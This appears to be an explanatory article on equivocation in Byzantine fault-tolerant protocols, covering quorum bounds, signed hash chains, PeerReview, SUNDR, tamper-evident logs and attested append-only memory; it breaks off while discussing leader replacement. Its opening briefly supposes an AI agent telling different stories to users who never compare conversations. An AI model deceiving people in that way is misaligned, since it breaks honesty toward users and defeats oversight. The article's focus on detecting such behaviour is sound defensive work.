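# Non-equivocation in Byzantine fault-tolerant systems, and what it implies for AI agents

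## What is equivocation, and why does it take extra machines to tolerate?

A distributed system is a group of computers that do one job together by exchanging messages over a network. Suppose machine A has to announce which of two payments comes first, and it sends "payment 1" to machine B and "payment 2" to machine C. Both messages are well formed and come from A, so neither B nor C can find anything wrong by checking only its own copy. If each acts on what it received, their records diverge, and every later step builds on those mismatched records.

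This behaviour is called equivocation, which means sending conflicting messages to different receivers when the rules require the same message for all. *Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) named it and described it as "telling different stories to different entities". Computer scientists had already been working on the problem for decades, because a group of machines needs more members to survive equivocation than to survive ordinary breakdowns. The problem also matters for AI agents, because one agent may deal with thousands of people who never compare their conversations.

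### What counts as equivocation

*On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, 2012) formally defines equivocation as sending different messages to different replicas in the same round when the protocol called for the same one. A bank's server that sends each customer a different balance is not equivocating, because it is supposed to send different messages. Tendermint, a protocol that keeps the ledgers of many blockchains in agreement, allows each machine one vote per voting step. A machine double-signs if it signs two votes for the same step, either for two different blocks or for a block and for no block at all (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, *SoK*, 2026). The penalty is part of the money that the machine has at stake.

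A sender that gives everyone the same false value does not equivocate. Castro and Liskov (1999) dealt with this case in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, where they built a replicated file system in which one lead machine picks the time stamp for each change. Their protocol stops a faulty leader from sending different times to different machines, but the leader can still send the same wrong time to all of them. The other machines therefore need a separate way to judge whether the time is plausible.

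A machine that sends its message to B and nothing to C leaves C uninformed, but it hasn't equivocated, because C holds nothing that contradicts B. Chun and colleagues do count it as equivocation if the machine sends C a statement that no such message exists. Their example is a server that pretends to one client that it doesn't know about data it has promised another client to broadcast.

In Byzantine fault tolerance, equivocation means sending conflicting messages to different recipients, even if each message is clear. The everyday sense of speaking vaguely to avoid commitment doesn't apply, so sending everyone the same ambiguous message is not equivocation.

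### Machines, faults and networks

A service that has to survive breakdowns usually runs on several machines, called replicas, each of which holds a full copy of the service and executes the same requests in the same order. The number of replicas is *n*, and the largest number that may be faulty is *f*. A replica with a crash fault stops and does nothing more, so it cannot equivocate. A replica with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including equivocating, sending false data, following an attacker's instructions or coordinating with other faulty replicas.

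The number *f* is an assumption, and it can be wrong. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), Castro and Liskov warned that replication brings little benefit when replicas tend to fail together. Their method cannot mask a software error that strikes every replica at once, and they recommended using different administrators, locations and configurations to make simultaneous failures less likely.

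On an asynchronous network, messages may take arbitrarily long and may arrive out of order, so a machine waiting for a reply cannot tell whether the other side has crashed or is merely slow. Designers want two properties from a protocol on such a network. Safety means that nothing wrong is ever accepted. For instance, no two correct replicas put different requests in the same slot, a numbered position that may hold at most one message. Liveness means that the system eventually makes progress. Castro and Liskov's protocol, generally known as PBFT, needs no timing assumption for safety, but it guarantees liveness only if message delays do not keep growing indefinitely.

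Protocols in this field often use three cryptographic tools. A hash function turns data of any length into a short digest, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest, so machines can compare digests instead of the data itself. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A message authentication code, or MAC, is a similar value that two machines produce and check with a secret key they share.

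Unlike a MAC, a signature lets a receiver prove to others who sent a message. This property is called transferable authentication. If A signs "payment 1" for B and "payment 2" for C, any outsider can compare the two signed messages and verify that A equivocated. When B receives a message with a valid MAC from A, B knows that A sent it, because only A and B hold the key. But B could have computed the same MAC itself, so B can't use it to prove to C that A sent the message. Attaching a list of MACs, one for each receiver, doesn't provide transferable authentication either, because a faulty sender can make some entries valid and others invalid.

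Systems still use MACs because they take far less computation than signatures. On the 200 MHz processor that Castro and Liskov used as a reference in 1999, producing one signature took 43 milliseconds and computing one MAC took about 10 microseconds. They used signatures only for the rare messages that replace a failed leader and MACs for everything else.

### The generals of 1982

The word "Byzantine" comes from a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). An army is camped around a city, and its generals can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, but some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

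With three generals, a single traitor defeats every possible scheme. Suppose the first lieutenant receives the order "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant reports that his own order was "retreat". Either the commander is loyal and the second lieutenant invented the report, or the commander is a traitor who sent two different orders. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so he cannot tell them apart. Since he must obey a loyal commander, he has to attack whenever the commander's message reads "attack". By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant has to retreat whenever his message reads "retreat", so a traitorous commander can make one lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

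Adding a fourth general fixes this. Each of the three lieutenants sends the order he received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three orders he holds, or retreats if there is no majority. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal and report truthfully, so they hold the same three orders and reach the same decision. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each of the other two still holds two true copies of the commander's order and one false one, so he follows the true order.

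The minimum number of generals needed to tolerate *f* traitors is 3*f* + 1. Lamport and colleagues derived this from the case of three generals, who cannot tolerate even one traitor. If a scheme could handle *f* traitors among 3*f* generals, three generals could use it to tolerate one traitor by each simulating *f* of the 3*f* generals.

All this assumes that a lieutenant can misreport what the commander sent him. Unforgeable signatures prevent that, and the same 1982 paper shows that the problem can then be solved for any number of traitors. Suppose the commander sends a signed "attack" to one lieutenant and a signed "retreat" to the other. Each forwards the order he received, so both hold the same two signed orders, and they reach the same decision by applying the same fixed rule to the pair.

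The solution assumes that a lieutenant can detect the absence of a message. On an asynchronous network he can't, because the other lieutenant's copy may still be on its way, or may never come if the other lieutenant is the traitor. At some point he must act without it. Signatures will still expose the commander once the lieutenants compare orders, but by then one may have attacked and the other retreated. Clement and colleagues proved that on such networks the minimum returns to 3*f* + 1 machines, even with signatures.

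### Counting the overlap

Replicas on an asynchronous network decide by quorum, the number of matching votes a machine needs before it acts on them. For liveness, the quorum can be at most *n* − *f*, because up to *f* replicas may never answer and a larger quorum could leave the system waiting forever. For safety, it must be large enough that two quorums can't approve conflicting messages for the same slot.

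The overlap between quorums protects safety. Any two quorums of *q* replicas drawn from a total of *n* have at least 2*q* − *n* members in common. With four replicas, at most one of them faulty, and quorums of three, two quorums share at least 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 replicas. At least one of those is correct, and a correct replica votes only once per slot, so two quorums cannot form for different messages in the same slot.

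With three replicas instead of four, the quorum has to shrink to two, since a quorum of three would let one silent replica halt the whole service. Two quorums of two may share only 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 replica, and that replica may be faulty. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the faulty replica, A, leads the group. A sends one proposal to B and a different one to C, each with its own vote for that proposal. B adds its vote to A's and has a majority of two out of three, and C does the same for the other proposal. B and C then execute different requests, even though both have followed the rules.

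The general bound follows in the same way. Castro and Liskov ask when a client can be sure of reading the last value written. The service may have stored that value at only *n* − *f* replicas, and the read may rely on a different set of *n* − *f*. The two sets may share as few as *n* − 2*f* replicas. All *f* faulty replicas may be among those shared, since the *f* that did not respond may be correct but slow. That leaves as few as *n* − 3*f* correct replicas in the overlap. The client needs at least one, so *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1.

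If more replicas are faulty than the bound allows, the guarantee no longer holds at all. Chun and colleagues describe four replicas, two of them faulty, while the two correct ones cannot reach each other. The faulty pair forms a quorum of three with one correct replica for one client's request, and later forms a second quorum with the other correct replica for another client's request in the same position.

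Widely used systems still require the larger overlap. Tendermint, which has secured the Cosmos Hub blockchain since 2019, gives each machine voting power in proportion to its stake and requires more than two-thirds of the total to make a decision. Any two quorums therefore share more than one-third of the voting power, and the protocol assumes that faulty machines hold less than one-third.

### When the shared machine has only one vote

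If A in the three-replica example could not cast two different votes in the same slot, at most one proposal could reach a quorum, even if A misbehaved in every other way. Two conflicting proposals would need two votes each, or four in total, but three machines with one vote each can cast only three.

So the overlap only has to contain one replica, whether correct or faulty. The requirement relaxes from *n* − 3*f* ≥ 1 to *n* − 2*f* ≥ 1, and the minimum drops from 3*f* + 1 machines to 2*f* + 1. Systems that guard only against crashes need the same number for the same reason, since a machine that crashes never votes both ways. *Breaking Fault Lines* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figures: 3*f* + 1 for Byzantine faults, 2*f* + 1 for crash faults, and 2*f* + 1 for Byzantine faults when every replica has trusted hardware that prevents equivocation.

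| Faulty machines (*f*) | If they can vote both ways: machines / quorum / smallest overlap | If they cannot: machines / quorum / smallest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 / 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 / 1 |
| 2 | 7 / 5 / 3 | 5 / 3 / 1 |
| 3 | 10 / 7 / 4 | 7 / 4 / 1 |
| 10 | 31 / 21 / 11 | 21 / 11 / 1 |

In 2007, 25 years after the generals paper, Chun and colleagues argued that three parties cannot cope with one traitor "precisely because of equivocation", and that preventing it removes the need for the extra *f* machines. In PBFT, any two quorums must share at least one non-faulty replica. In their modified version, the shared replica can be faulty, because every replica must first enter its messages in a small trusted log that accepts only one entry per slot.

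The vote count above covers a single slot under a single leader, but a full protocol must also handle replacing a failed leader. During that replacement, the one machine that two quorums share may be the only participant that holds the latest decisions, and it may be faulty. Chun and colleagues had to add an extra phase to their protocol to force such a machine to disclose those decisions. Under the restriction, a faulty participant becomes, in Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi's words, "a non-equivocating Byzantine one, not a correct one", and it can still delay its messages or send none.

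Clement and colleagues proved that on asynchronous networks, non-equivocation alone leaves the minimum at 3*f* + 1. Lowering it to 2*f* + 1 also requires transferable authentication, which lets B pass A's message to C in a form that C can check for itself.

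## How does a signed hash chain expose a node that tells two stories?

If A signs its messages, B and C can prove that A equivocated, but only if they compare the two messages that conflict. A may have sent thousands, and B doesn't know which one to show C. With a hash chain, each new signature covers everything A has logged so far, so B and C only need to compare the latest signatures they hold.

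### Building the chain

Node A keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives, and it numbers the entries in order. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, compute the digest of entry *k* from the digest of the entry before it:

*h*ₖ = H(*h*ₖ₋₁ ‖ *s*ₖ ‖ *t*ₖ ‖ H(*c*ₖ))

H is a hash function and ‖ joins pieces of data end to end. Entry *k* has a sequence number *s*ₖ, a type *t*ₖ (such as "sent" or "received") and content *c*ₖ. The first entry builds on a fixed starting value that everyone knows. A signs the pair (*s*ₖ, *h*ₖ) and gives this signed digest to the node it is dealing with. The signed digest commits A to entry *k* and every entry before it.

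Suppose A writes five entries but keeps two versions of the fourth:

| Slot | Log for B | Digest | Log for C | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open account | *h*₁ | open account | *h*₁ |
| 2 | deposit 100 | *h*₂ | deposit 100 | *h*₂ |
| 3 | fee 1 | *h*₃ | fee 1 | *h*₃ |
| 4 | payment 1 | *h*₄ | payment 2 | *h*₄′ |
| 5 | end of day | *h*₅ | end of day | *h*₅′ |

The fifth entries are identical, but their digests differ because each is computed partly from the digest of slot 4, which differs between the two logs. B and C can detect the fork without exchanging their logs or knowing where to look. B holds A's signature on (5, *h*₅) and C holds A's signature on (5, *h*₅′). A correct node signs only one digest per slot, so these two short signed statements prove the fork to anyone who has A's public key. If the digests had matched, B and C would know that all five entries matched too.

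B and C may hold digests for different slots, say slots 4 and 5. They can ask A for the entry that links the two and recompute the chain from B's digest. The result will equal C's digest if A has kept a single log. If A has forked its log, no entry it can supply will produce C's digest. If A doesn't answer, that is suspicious but doesn't prove a fork, since A may just be slow.

The evidence is also reliable only if A alone controls its key. A thief who copied the key could sign a second history, and the pair of digests would look exactly like A's own equivocation.

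### A server that hides the end of its log

The chain doesn't stop A from forking its log. B and C each see a version that passes every check, and neither learns of the other version until someone compares the two.

*Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (Li, Krohn and colleagues, 2004) studied this problem in a file server. An attacker had broken into the main code servers of the Debian operating system a year earlier, and the goal was to let software projects store source code on machines they did not trust. In SUNDR, users sign the history and the server only stores it. In the simplest version, a user who wants to read or change a file first downloads the complete history of operations. The user checks the signatures and confirms that their own last operation is included, then adds the new operation and signs the whole history.

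The server can't forge an operation, but it can leave one out. Li and colleagues give an example with five operations, in which user A changes a file in the fourth and user B reads the same file in the fifth. The server hides the fourth operation from B, so B reads the old file and signs a history without A's change, although A has already signed a history that includes it. The history has now forked, because neither version extends the other. Each user checks that a new history contains their own last operation, so A will accept only extensions of A's history and B only extensions of B's. The server can therefore never show either user a new operation by the other without revealing the fork.

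*Building Secure File Systems out of Byzantine Storage* (Mazières and Shasha, 2002) defines this guarantee as fork consistency. If the server delays one user from seeing even a single change by another, the two never see each other's changes again. So when A accepts a change by B, they had identical views at least until B made that change.

Sending the full history for every operation would take too much bandwidth, so in the working system each user signs a digest of their current files together with a list of every user's version number. In the example, A's last signature covers the versions (A 3, B 1) and B's covers (A 2, B 2). A's list has the higher version number for A, and B's list has the higher one for B, so neither state can have come after the other. Any client that sees both lists can therefore detect that the server has forked the history.

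Without a trusted party online, no file system can promise more than fork consistency. If A makes a change and disconnects before B arrives, and B has no other way to learn that A was there, the server can discard A's work. Li and colleagues suggest a small trusted machine that updates one file every 5 seconds. Users who can see its latest update know that the server cannot have been showing them different histories for more than 5 seconds. Users who are online together can instead exchange their latest operations directly.

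### Witnesses that compare on everyone's behalf

In larger networks, a node may never communicate with the nodes that hold the conflicting digest. PeerReview therefore assigns each node witnesses, which are other nodes that check it and compare its digests. Haeberlen and colleagues illustrate the need for witnesses with a server that has 10 units of storage to allocate. It grants 8 units to one client and 5 to another, and keeps a separate log for each. Either log on its own shows correct behaviour.

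PeerReview first makes sure both sides log every exchange. The sender logs its message before sending it, then attaches the previous digest, the sequence number and its signature on the new digest. The receiver recomputes the digest and discards the message if the signature doesn't match. Otherwise it logs the receipt and returns a signed digest of its own. Each side then holds proof that the other logged the message. A node can't invent a receipt, because a valid receipt entry must include the sender's signed digest.

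Every node forwards the signed digests it receives to the witnesses of the node that signed them. Periodically, a witness takes the lowest-numbered and highest-numbered digests it holds for a node and demands all the log entries between them. If the node has kept a single log, the hash chain computed from those entries passes through all the other digests the witness holds. The storage server has two logs, so it cannot produce such a chain.

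A dishonest client could protect the server by not forwarding the server's digests. To prevent this, a client's witnesses search its log for digests from other nodes and send them to those nodes' witnesses. Every witness of one node may have to contact every witness of another, so the number of messages in PeerReview grows with the square of the number of witnesses per node. *TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) removed this growth by adding a trusted counter to each node.

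The witnesses also check whether the logged behaviour was correct. Each one runs a reference copy of the node's program from a recorded state, feeds it the logged inputs and compares its outputs with those in the log. This works only if the program is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Programmers therefore have to log the time of each event and the starting values of any random number generators. They also have to keep passwords, keys and private text out of the checked part, because any node may audit it.

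In PeerReview, a node is exposed when another node holds proof of its misbehaviour that any correct node can check. It is suspected when it fails to acknowledge a message or hand over its log, and it can clear itself by responding. If every faulty node has at least one correct witness, PeerReview guarantees that correct nodes eventually expose or permanently suspect a node responsible for each detectable fault. They never expose a correct node. A fault is detectable only if its effects reach a correct node through a message. A weather station that reports a false wind speed goes undetected, because replaying its program cannot reveal the real wind speed.

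In one test, Haeberlen and colleagues ran PeerReview on ePOST, an email system whose users' machines store the mail. Three faulty nodes held all the full replicas of an object, and when another node requested it, they replied that it did not exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply, even though the node that had stored the object and the node that requested it were never online at the same time.

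Detection still comes after the harm. Haeberlen and colleagues caution that accountability alone is not enough when a fault cannot be undone, as when a cash machine pays out money. In their tests, witnesses ran audits every 10 seconds. Longer intervals would reduce traffic but delay detection.

The other overheads depend mainly on the number of witnesses. With five witnesses per node, average traffic in ePOST rose from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second per node. File servers with two witnesses each kept only about a third of their throughput, since each server also had to replay the work of two others. Signing added about 1.5 milliseconds to each request.

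For a firm guarantee, the number of witnesses per node has to grow with the network. If up to a tenth of the nodes may be faulty, a network of 130 needs 13 witnesses per node, and Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that this was about the largest network the home broadband of the time could support. They estimated that ePOST could grow beyond 10,000 nodes if the guarantee were relaxed to allow a one-in-a-million chance that some node has only faulty witnesses, and the same chance of missing any given fault. By their formula, a network of 10,000 nodes then needs 10 witnesses per node instead of 1,000. Witnesses also forward only a random sample of the digests.

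### Shorter proofs from trees

To check an old entry against a recent digest, an auditor of a hash chain has to process every entry in between. For a log of 80 million events, that can mean 800 megabytes of data. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) replaced the chain with a tree and measured about 3 kilobytes for the same proof.

Their structure builds on the Merkle tree. The logger hashes each event, then hashes the resulting digests in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single digest, called the root, remains. The logger signs the root after each new event. To prove that event 3 is in a log of eight, it supplies the event and three digests: one for event 4, one for events 1 and 2 together, and one for events 5 to 8 together. The auditor combines them and checks that the result equals the signed root. Doubling the log adds only one digest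 to the proof.

The logger can also prove that a newer log continues an older one. Suppose an auditor holds signed roots for the first three events and for the first seven. The logger sends five digests, one each for events 1–2, event 3, event 4, events 5–6, and event 7. The auditor computes the later root from all five, then computes the earlier root by treating everything after event 3 as empty. If both results match the signed roots, the first three events are unchanged. A logger that has forked its history can't produce such a proof for roots on different branches.

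Short proofs let auditors check only the events that concern them, so many organisations can share one logger. But someone still has to compare the roots. Crosby and Wallach point out that if a logger knows nobody will audit a root, it can tamper freely with the history behind it. In their design, clients must therefore pass on every root they receive, and at least one auditor must be honest. A stricter design requires witnesses to cosign a root before anyone accepts it.

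The design was soon used on a large scale. Nordberg (2014) noted in *Auditable logs?* that Certificate Transparency was using such trees for its public logs of the certificates that identify websites.

### What evidence can prove afterwards

Two signed digests for one slot prove a fault, but some faults leave no such pair. *Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine Decision Tasks* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways a faulty node can send something it should not. A node equivocates if it sends two messages that no correct node would send in the same run. This is slightly broader than the usual definition, since the messages need not belong to the same slot. A node commits an evasion fault if it sends a message without first receiving the messages that should have led to it, for example if it announces that a payment has been approved when it never received an approval.

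They proved that when message delays have no known limit, only these two kinds of fault can justify a permanent accusation. Other nodes can't distinguish a silent faulty node from a correct one whose messages are late, so permanently accusing a silent node might condemn an innocent one. They also proved that if a protocol tolerates *t* faulty nodes and its safety fails anyway, at least *t* + 1 nodes have equivocated or evaded. Otherwise, one could replace all the other faulty nodes with correct but slow ones, and safety would still fail with at most *t* faulty nodes, which the protocol rules out.

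Equivocation is easier to prove than evasion. The conflicting signed messages are complete evidence, and correct nodes only have to pass on what they receive until one of them has both. To prove evasion, a node needs to know what the sender did not receive. Suppose R sends a message to P, which prompts P to send one to Q, which prompts Q to send one to S. When Q's message arrives, S cannot tell whether Q really heard from P. Perhaps it did, and further messages from P and Q are delayed. Or perhaps P sent nothing, Q made its message up, and both have stopped sending messages.

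Q can prove what P sent by enclosing P's signed message. For S to check P as well, P must have signed R's message together with its own, so that Q cannot remove R's part. The enclosures get longer with every step.

Civit and colleagues make evasion harmless with a general method for converting existing protocols. Each node broadcasts every message to the whole group along with a record of what it has received, and the others act on the message only after verifying that record. Safety can then fail only through equivocation, which leaves proof. In the worst case, the method multiplies a protocol's traffic by a factor proportional to the square of the number of nodes.

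PeerReview can catch evasion by replaying a node's log, but only if the node provides the log. A node that refuses remains suspected and may never be proved guilty, which Civit and colleagues consider PeerReview's main weakness. A later paper from the same group classifies PeerReview as producing no evidence that outsiders can verify. That seems too harsh for exposed nodes, since the evidence against them is designed for any correct node to check, but it does fit nodes that are only suspected.

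### Finding the culprits when agreement fails

Replicas that vote by quorum may accept conflicting decisions once a third or more of them are faulty. *As easy as ABC* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2022) addresses how replicas can agree when possible and identify the culprits when agreement fails. Its solution adds a confirmation round in which every replica sends its decision to every other, so traffic grows with the square of the number of replicas. *Scalable Accountable Byzantine Agreement and Beyond* (Civit, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents ABC++, a method that reduces this traffic and can be added to any agreement protocol without changing how the protocol works inside.

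ABC++ starts when the underlying protocol has produced a provisional decision. A private lottery selects a committee, and each member can prove that it was chosen. The members sign a digest of their decision and send it to everyone. A machine confirms its own decision once it has matching signatures from about two-thirds of the expected number of members, which it keeps as a certificate. If two machines confirm different decisions, their certificates must overlap, just as quorums do, by about a third of the committee, and every member in the overlap has signed both decisions.

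At this point the proof exists, but its two halves may be on different machines. Civit and colleagues call this forensic support, and use the term accountability only when every correct machine obtains the whole proof. To achieve accountability, machines forward their certificates to randomly chosen others, and any machine that receives two conflicting certificates broadcasts both. Each machine relays only one certificate per decision, so little traffic is needed when everyone agrees. The certificates must include the lottery proofs, because otherwise an attacker could flood the network with fake certificates signed by separate groups of machines that were never on the committee. No machine would have signed two conflicting certificates, so they would not incriminate anyone.

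Agreement still requires that somewhat fewer than a third of the machines be faulty. Forensic support holds for any number of faulty machines, and accountability holds as long as some fixed fraction of the machines, which may be as small as 1%, remains correct. These guarantees fail only with negligible probability. Accountability also assumes that when a message is on its way to a machine, an attacker cannot take over that machine until it has received and forwarded the message.

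ABC++ adds one round of messages before a decision. If agreement fails, detection takes two more rounds, or a number that grows with the logarithm of the group's size if the designers want to send fewer messages. In an example from Civit and colleagues, the expected committee has 1,582 members, certificates need 1,000 signatures, and at least 80% of machines are correct in normal operation. This guarantees 101 proven culprits, with a failure probability of about one in a trillion. That is well below a third of the committee, which would be 527, because the safety margins account for most of the overlap between certificates. The older method proves guilt against a third of all machines, which is far more than 101 in a network the size of Ethereum, with roughly one million validators.

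On a 2021 laptop, checking a certificate with 1,000 signatures took about 49 milliseconds. Assembling one took 45 milliseconds in the usual mode and 647 milliseconds if the machine had to verify each signature with the slower method. These timings cover only the cryptography, not a network running the whole protocol. The lottery proofs add about 52 kilobytes to each certificate, though a newer lottery scheme could shrink them to about 80 bytes under stronger cryptographic assumptions.

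By the time any machine can compare two conflicting certificates, correct machines have already made different decisions. The proof cannot reverse a payment that one of them has made, but it can keep the culprits out of later rounds. Civit, Dzulfikar and colleagues (2025) observed that even a weak form of accountability is enough to identify and exclude malicious machines from a group that must agree repeatedly.

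## How does attested append-only memory stop the second story?

A node can fork its hash chain because its own software holds the signing key and can sign multiple versions. Attested append-only memory (A2M), designed by Chun and colleagues, moves the key and the log out of that software's reach and into a trusted component. This is a small piece of hardware or isolated software that follows its specification even if the computer around it (the host) does not. The host still controls what gets logged, but it can get only one signed entry per slot, so readers don't have to find each other and compare digests before they act.

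*Survivable Consensus Objects* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) described a precursor to A2M in which each client of a shared service had a timed append-only array. A client could add values to its array but never change or erase them. With ordinary shared memory, a malicious client could write one value, let a second client read it, and replace it before a third client looked. The arrays prevented this, and a time stamp on each value partly recorded the order in which different clients had written. A group of servers enforced the append-only rule, with each correct server endorsing only one value per position. According to Chun and colleagues, this approach needs more than four times as many servers as may be faulty, whereas an A2M component works inside one machine and sends no network messages. Correia and colleagues had also moved message ordering into a trusted component, according to the survey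 *Half a Century of Distributed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus* (2024).

### Five operations, none of which overwrites

An A2M component can keep several logs for different purposes. It offers five operations on a log *q*:

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| append(*q*, *x*) | Puts the value *x* in the next slot |
| lookup(*q*, *k*, *z*) | Returns a signed statement about slot *k* |
| end(*q*, *z*) | Returns a signed statement about the last filled slot |
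| truncate(*q*, *k*) | Deletes every entry before slot *k* |
| advance(*q*, *k*, *d*, *x*) | Jumps forward to slot *k* and puts *x* there |

When append fills slot *k* with the value *x*, the component also computes a digest of the whole log so far:

*d*ₖ = H(*k* ‖ *x* ‖ *d*ₖ₋₁)

H is again a hash function, and the chain starts from *d*₀ = 0. The value *x* is usually a digest of the real message, so every slot can have the same small size, such as 32 bytes.

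No combination of these operations can replace what a slot contains. Append and advance write only to slots after the last filled one, and append must use the next slot. Truncate frees memory but doesn't reset the numbering, so the host can't refill a deleted slot. If the component runs out of space, append fails.

Lookup and end return an attestation, a signed statement from the component about its own state. The attestation includes a nonce *z*, a fresh random number that the reader supplies. For a filled slot, it gives the value and the digest. Otherwise, it marks the slot as still unassigned, skipped by an advance, or deleted by the component. The host therefore can't present a deleted entry as a never-used slot.

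A2M cannot by itself stop a host with two components, or two logs for the same purpose, from keeping a different story in each. Readers must know beforehand which key and which log belong to the host, and accept no others.

### What an attestation proves to a reader

Suppose the rules require machine A to record its fourth payment in slot 4. B requests a lookup of slot 4 and receives an attestation for "payment 1". If C asks about slot 4 a week later, A can only supply the same value or none. If both receive a value, they can therefore rely on it being the same, even if they never communicate. The payment may still be wrong, because the component doesn't check whether what it stores is correct.

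This works only if the rules tie each message to a particular slot. Otherwise, A could log payment 1 in slot 4 and payment 2 in slot 5, then show one entry to B and the other to C.

A lookup of slot 4 doesn't show whether slot 5 exists, so a host could still hide its most recent entries. The end operation prevents this. C sends A a nonce and demands an end attestation that contains it. A can't reuse an old attestation, because it would contain a different nonce. If the new attestation lists slot 4 as the last entry, then slot 4 was still the last entry when C sent the nonce. A may add more entries afterward, so C has to ask again whenever it needs current information.

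The advance operation is useful when a host has to commit to individual messages but not to a complete history. It also lets a replica that has missed part of a history rejoin at a later point. The host permanently gives up the slots it skips, but everything the component attested before the advance remains valid.

The jump also means that matching digests no longer guarantee matching earlier entries. Normally, two logs with the same digest in slot 5 have the same first five entries. But when a host jumps ahead, it supplies the digest from which the chain continues. A host whose second entry differs from everyone else's could jump to slot 5, supply the digest that the others have for slot 4, and get a matching digest for slot 5. Chun and colleagues noted that a stricter interface could prevent this, but their protocols didn't need one.

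### Two faulty replicas out of four

In PBFT, the leader assigns each request a slot and sends this proposal to the other replicas. Each replica that accepts the proposal sends a "prepare" vote to all the others. Once a replica has a quorum of matching votes (three out of four), it sends a "commit" vote. When it has three matching commit votes, it executes the request and replies to the client, which accepts a result after two matching replies.

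In the attack Chun and colleagues described, the leader *r*1 and replica *r*2 are faulty, while *r*0 and *r*3 are correct but can't reach each other. The leader proposes client *a*'s request to *r*0 and later client *b*'s request to *r*3, both for slot 1. *r*1 and *r*2 vote for both requests, so *r*0 executes *a*'s request first and *r*3 executes *b*'s first.

Each client needs only one faulty replica to match the reply from the correct one. If the two requests were withdrawals from an account that could cover only one, both clients would receive confirmation.

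### Protecting the clients

A2M-PBFT-E, the simpler of two repairs, protects the execution stage, in which replicas run the request and answer the client. The replicas vote as they do in PBFT. After executing a request, each replica appends the request's digest to its A2M log and attaches the attestation to its reply. The client waits for three matching replies instead of two, and their attested slots, requests and histories must also match.

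The faulty pair can still make *r*0 and *r*3 execute different requests. But *r*1 and *r*2 can each fill slot 1 only once. If both use it for *a*'s request, client *a* gets three matching replies and client *b* gets one. If they choose different requests, each client gets two, which is too few to accept. The service may stop, but the clients never accept conflicting results.

An operator who notices that the service has stopped can take it offline and find the point where the histories split. After repairing the replicas on the wrong branch, the operator gives them new logs, advances those logs to an earlier correct slot and restarts the service without losing any data.

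In a group of *n* replicas, the client waits for 2*f* + 1 matching replies, where *f* is (*n* − 1)/3 rounded down. Safety holds with up to 2*f* faulty replicas. At least one of the replies comes from a correct replica, so the result is right for the history that the attestations describe. Any two sets of replies that clients accept also have a replica in common, and that replica can attest to only one request and one history for the slot. Liveness holds only up to PBFT's usual limit of *f* faulty replicas, because with more faults there may not be enough correct replicas left to answer.

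### Protecting the replicas from each other

A2M-PBFT-EA also protects the agreement stage, in which the replicas vote. Before sending any vote or proposal, a replica must enter it in an A2M log, and the recipient rejects any message without a matching attestation. Replicas keep separate logs for prepare votes, commit votes, the checkpoints that let them discard old messages, and the two kinds of message used to replace a leader.

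These message logs use advance instead of append because each vote is independent of the others. A replica may have to vote on the same position again under a new leader, so each slot number consists of a view number, which identifies the period under one leader, followed by the request's position. Since slot numbers only go up, correct replicas must process requests one at a time and in order, whereas PBFT can have several in progress at once.

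Since no replica can vote twice in a slot, the quorum can shrink to ⌊(*n* − 1)/2⌋ + 1, and the protocol stays safe and live with up to ⌊(*n* − 1)/2⌋ faults. With four replicas the limit is still one fault, so tolerating the faulty pair, *r*1 and *r*2, takes a fifth replica. Suppose *r*0, *r*1 and *r*2 approve *a*'s request in slot 1 of a group of five. The faulty pair can't vote in that slot again, and *r*0 won't because it is correct. Only *r*3 and *r*4 can still vote for *b*'s request, which leaves it one vote short of the quorum of three. If *r*1 and *r*2 don't vote at all, the three correct replicas can go on without them.

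The safety proof depends on any two quorums overlapping, and the formula ensures this only when the number of replicas is odd. With four replicas, it gives a quorum of two, so two quorums may have no member in common.

For seven replicas, ⌊(7 − 1)/3⌋ is 2 and ⌊(7 − 1)/2⌋ is 3, which gives these bounds:

| Seven replicas | PBFT | A2M-PBFT-E | A2M-PBFT-EA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes needed for a decision | 5 | 5 | 4 |
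| Matching replies a client needs | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Safe with up to this many faults | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Live with up to this many faults | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Each repair has an advantage over the other. With three faulty replicas, A2M-PBFT-EA keeps running, while A2M-PBFT-E may stop. With four, A2M-PBFT-E still never gives a client a wrong result, but A2M-PBFT-EA could, because the faulty replicas can supply all the replies a client needs. Chun and colleagues suggested A2M-PBFT-E for high-volume banking, where a halt does less harm than an error, and A2M-PBFT-EA for uses such as space missions, where each extra replica is very expensive. A designer can also give A2M-PBFT-EA the same limits as A2M-PBFT-E by running it with the latter's larger quorums.

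Chun and colleagues also sketched how A2M could help Query/Update, a protocol in which clients coordinate the replicas and an operation can finish in a single round trip. With A2M, Query/Update would need 4*f* + 1 replicas to tolerate *f* faults, down from 5*f* + 1.

### Why replacing the leader is the hard step

If a leader fails, its successor has to find out which requests the group has already committed. In PBFT, the successor collects reports from a quorum, which includes, for every committed request, at least one correct replica that helped commit it.

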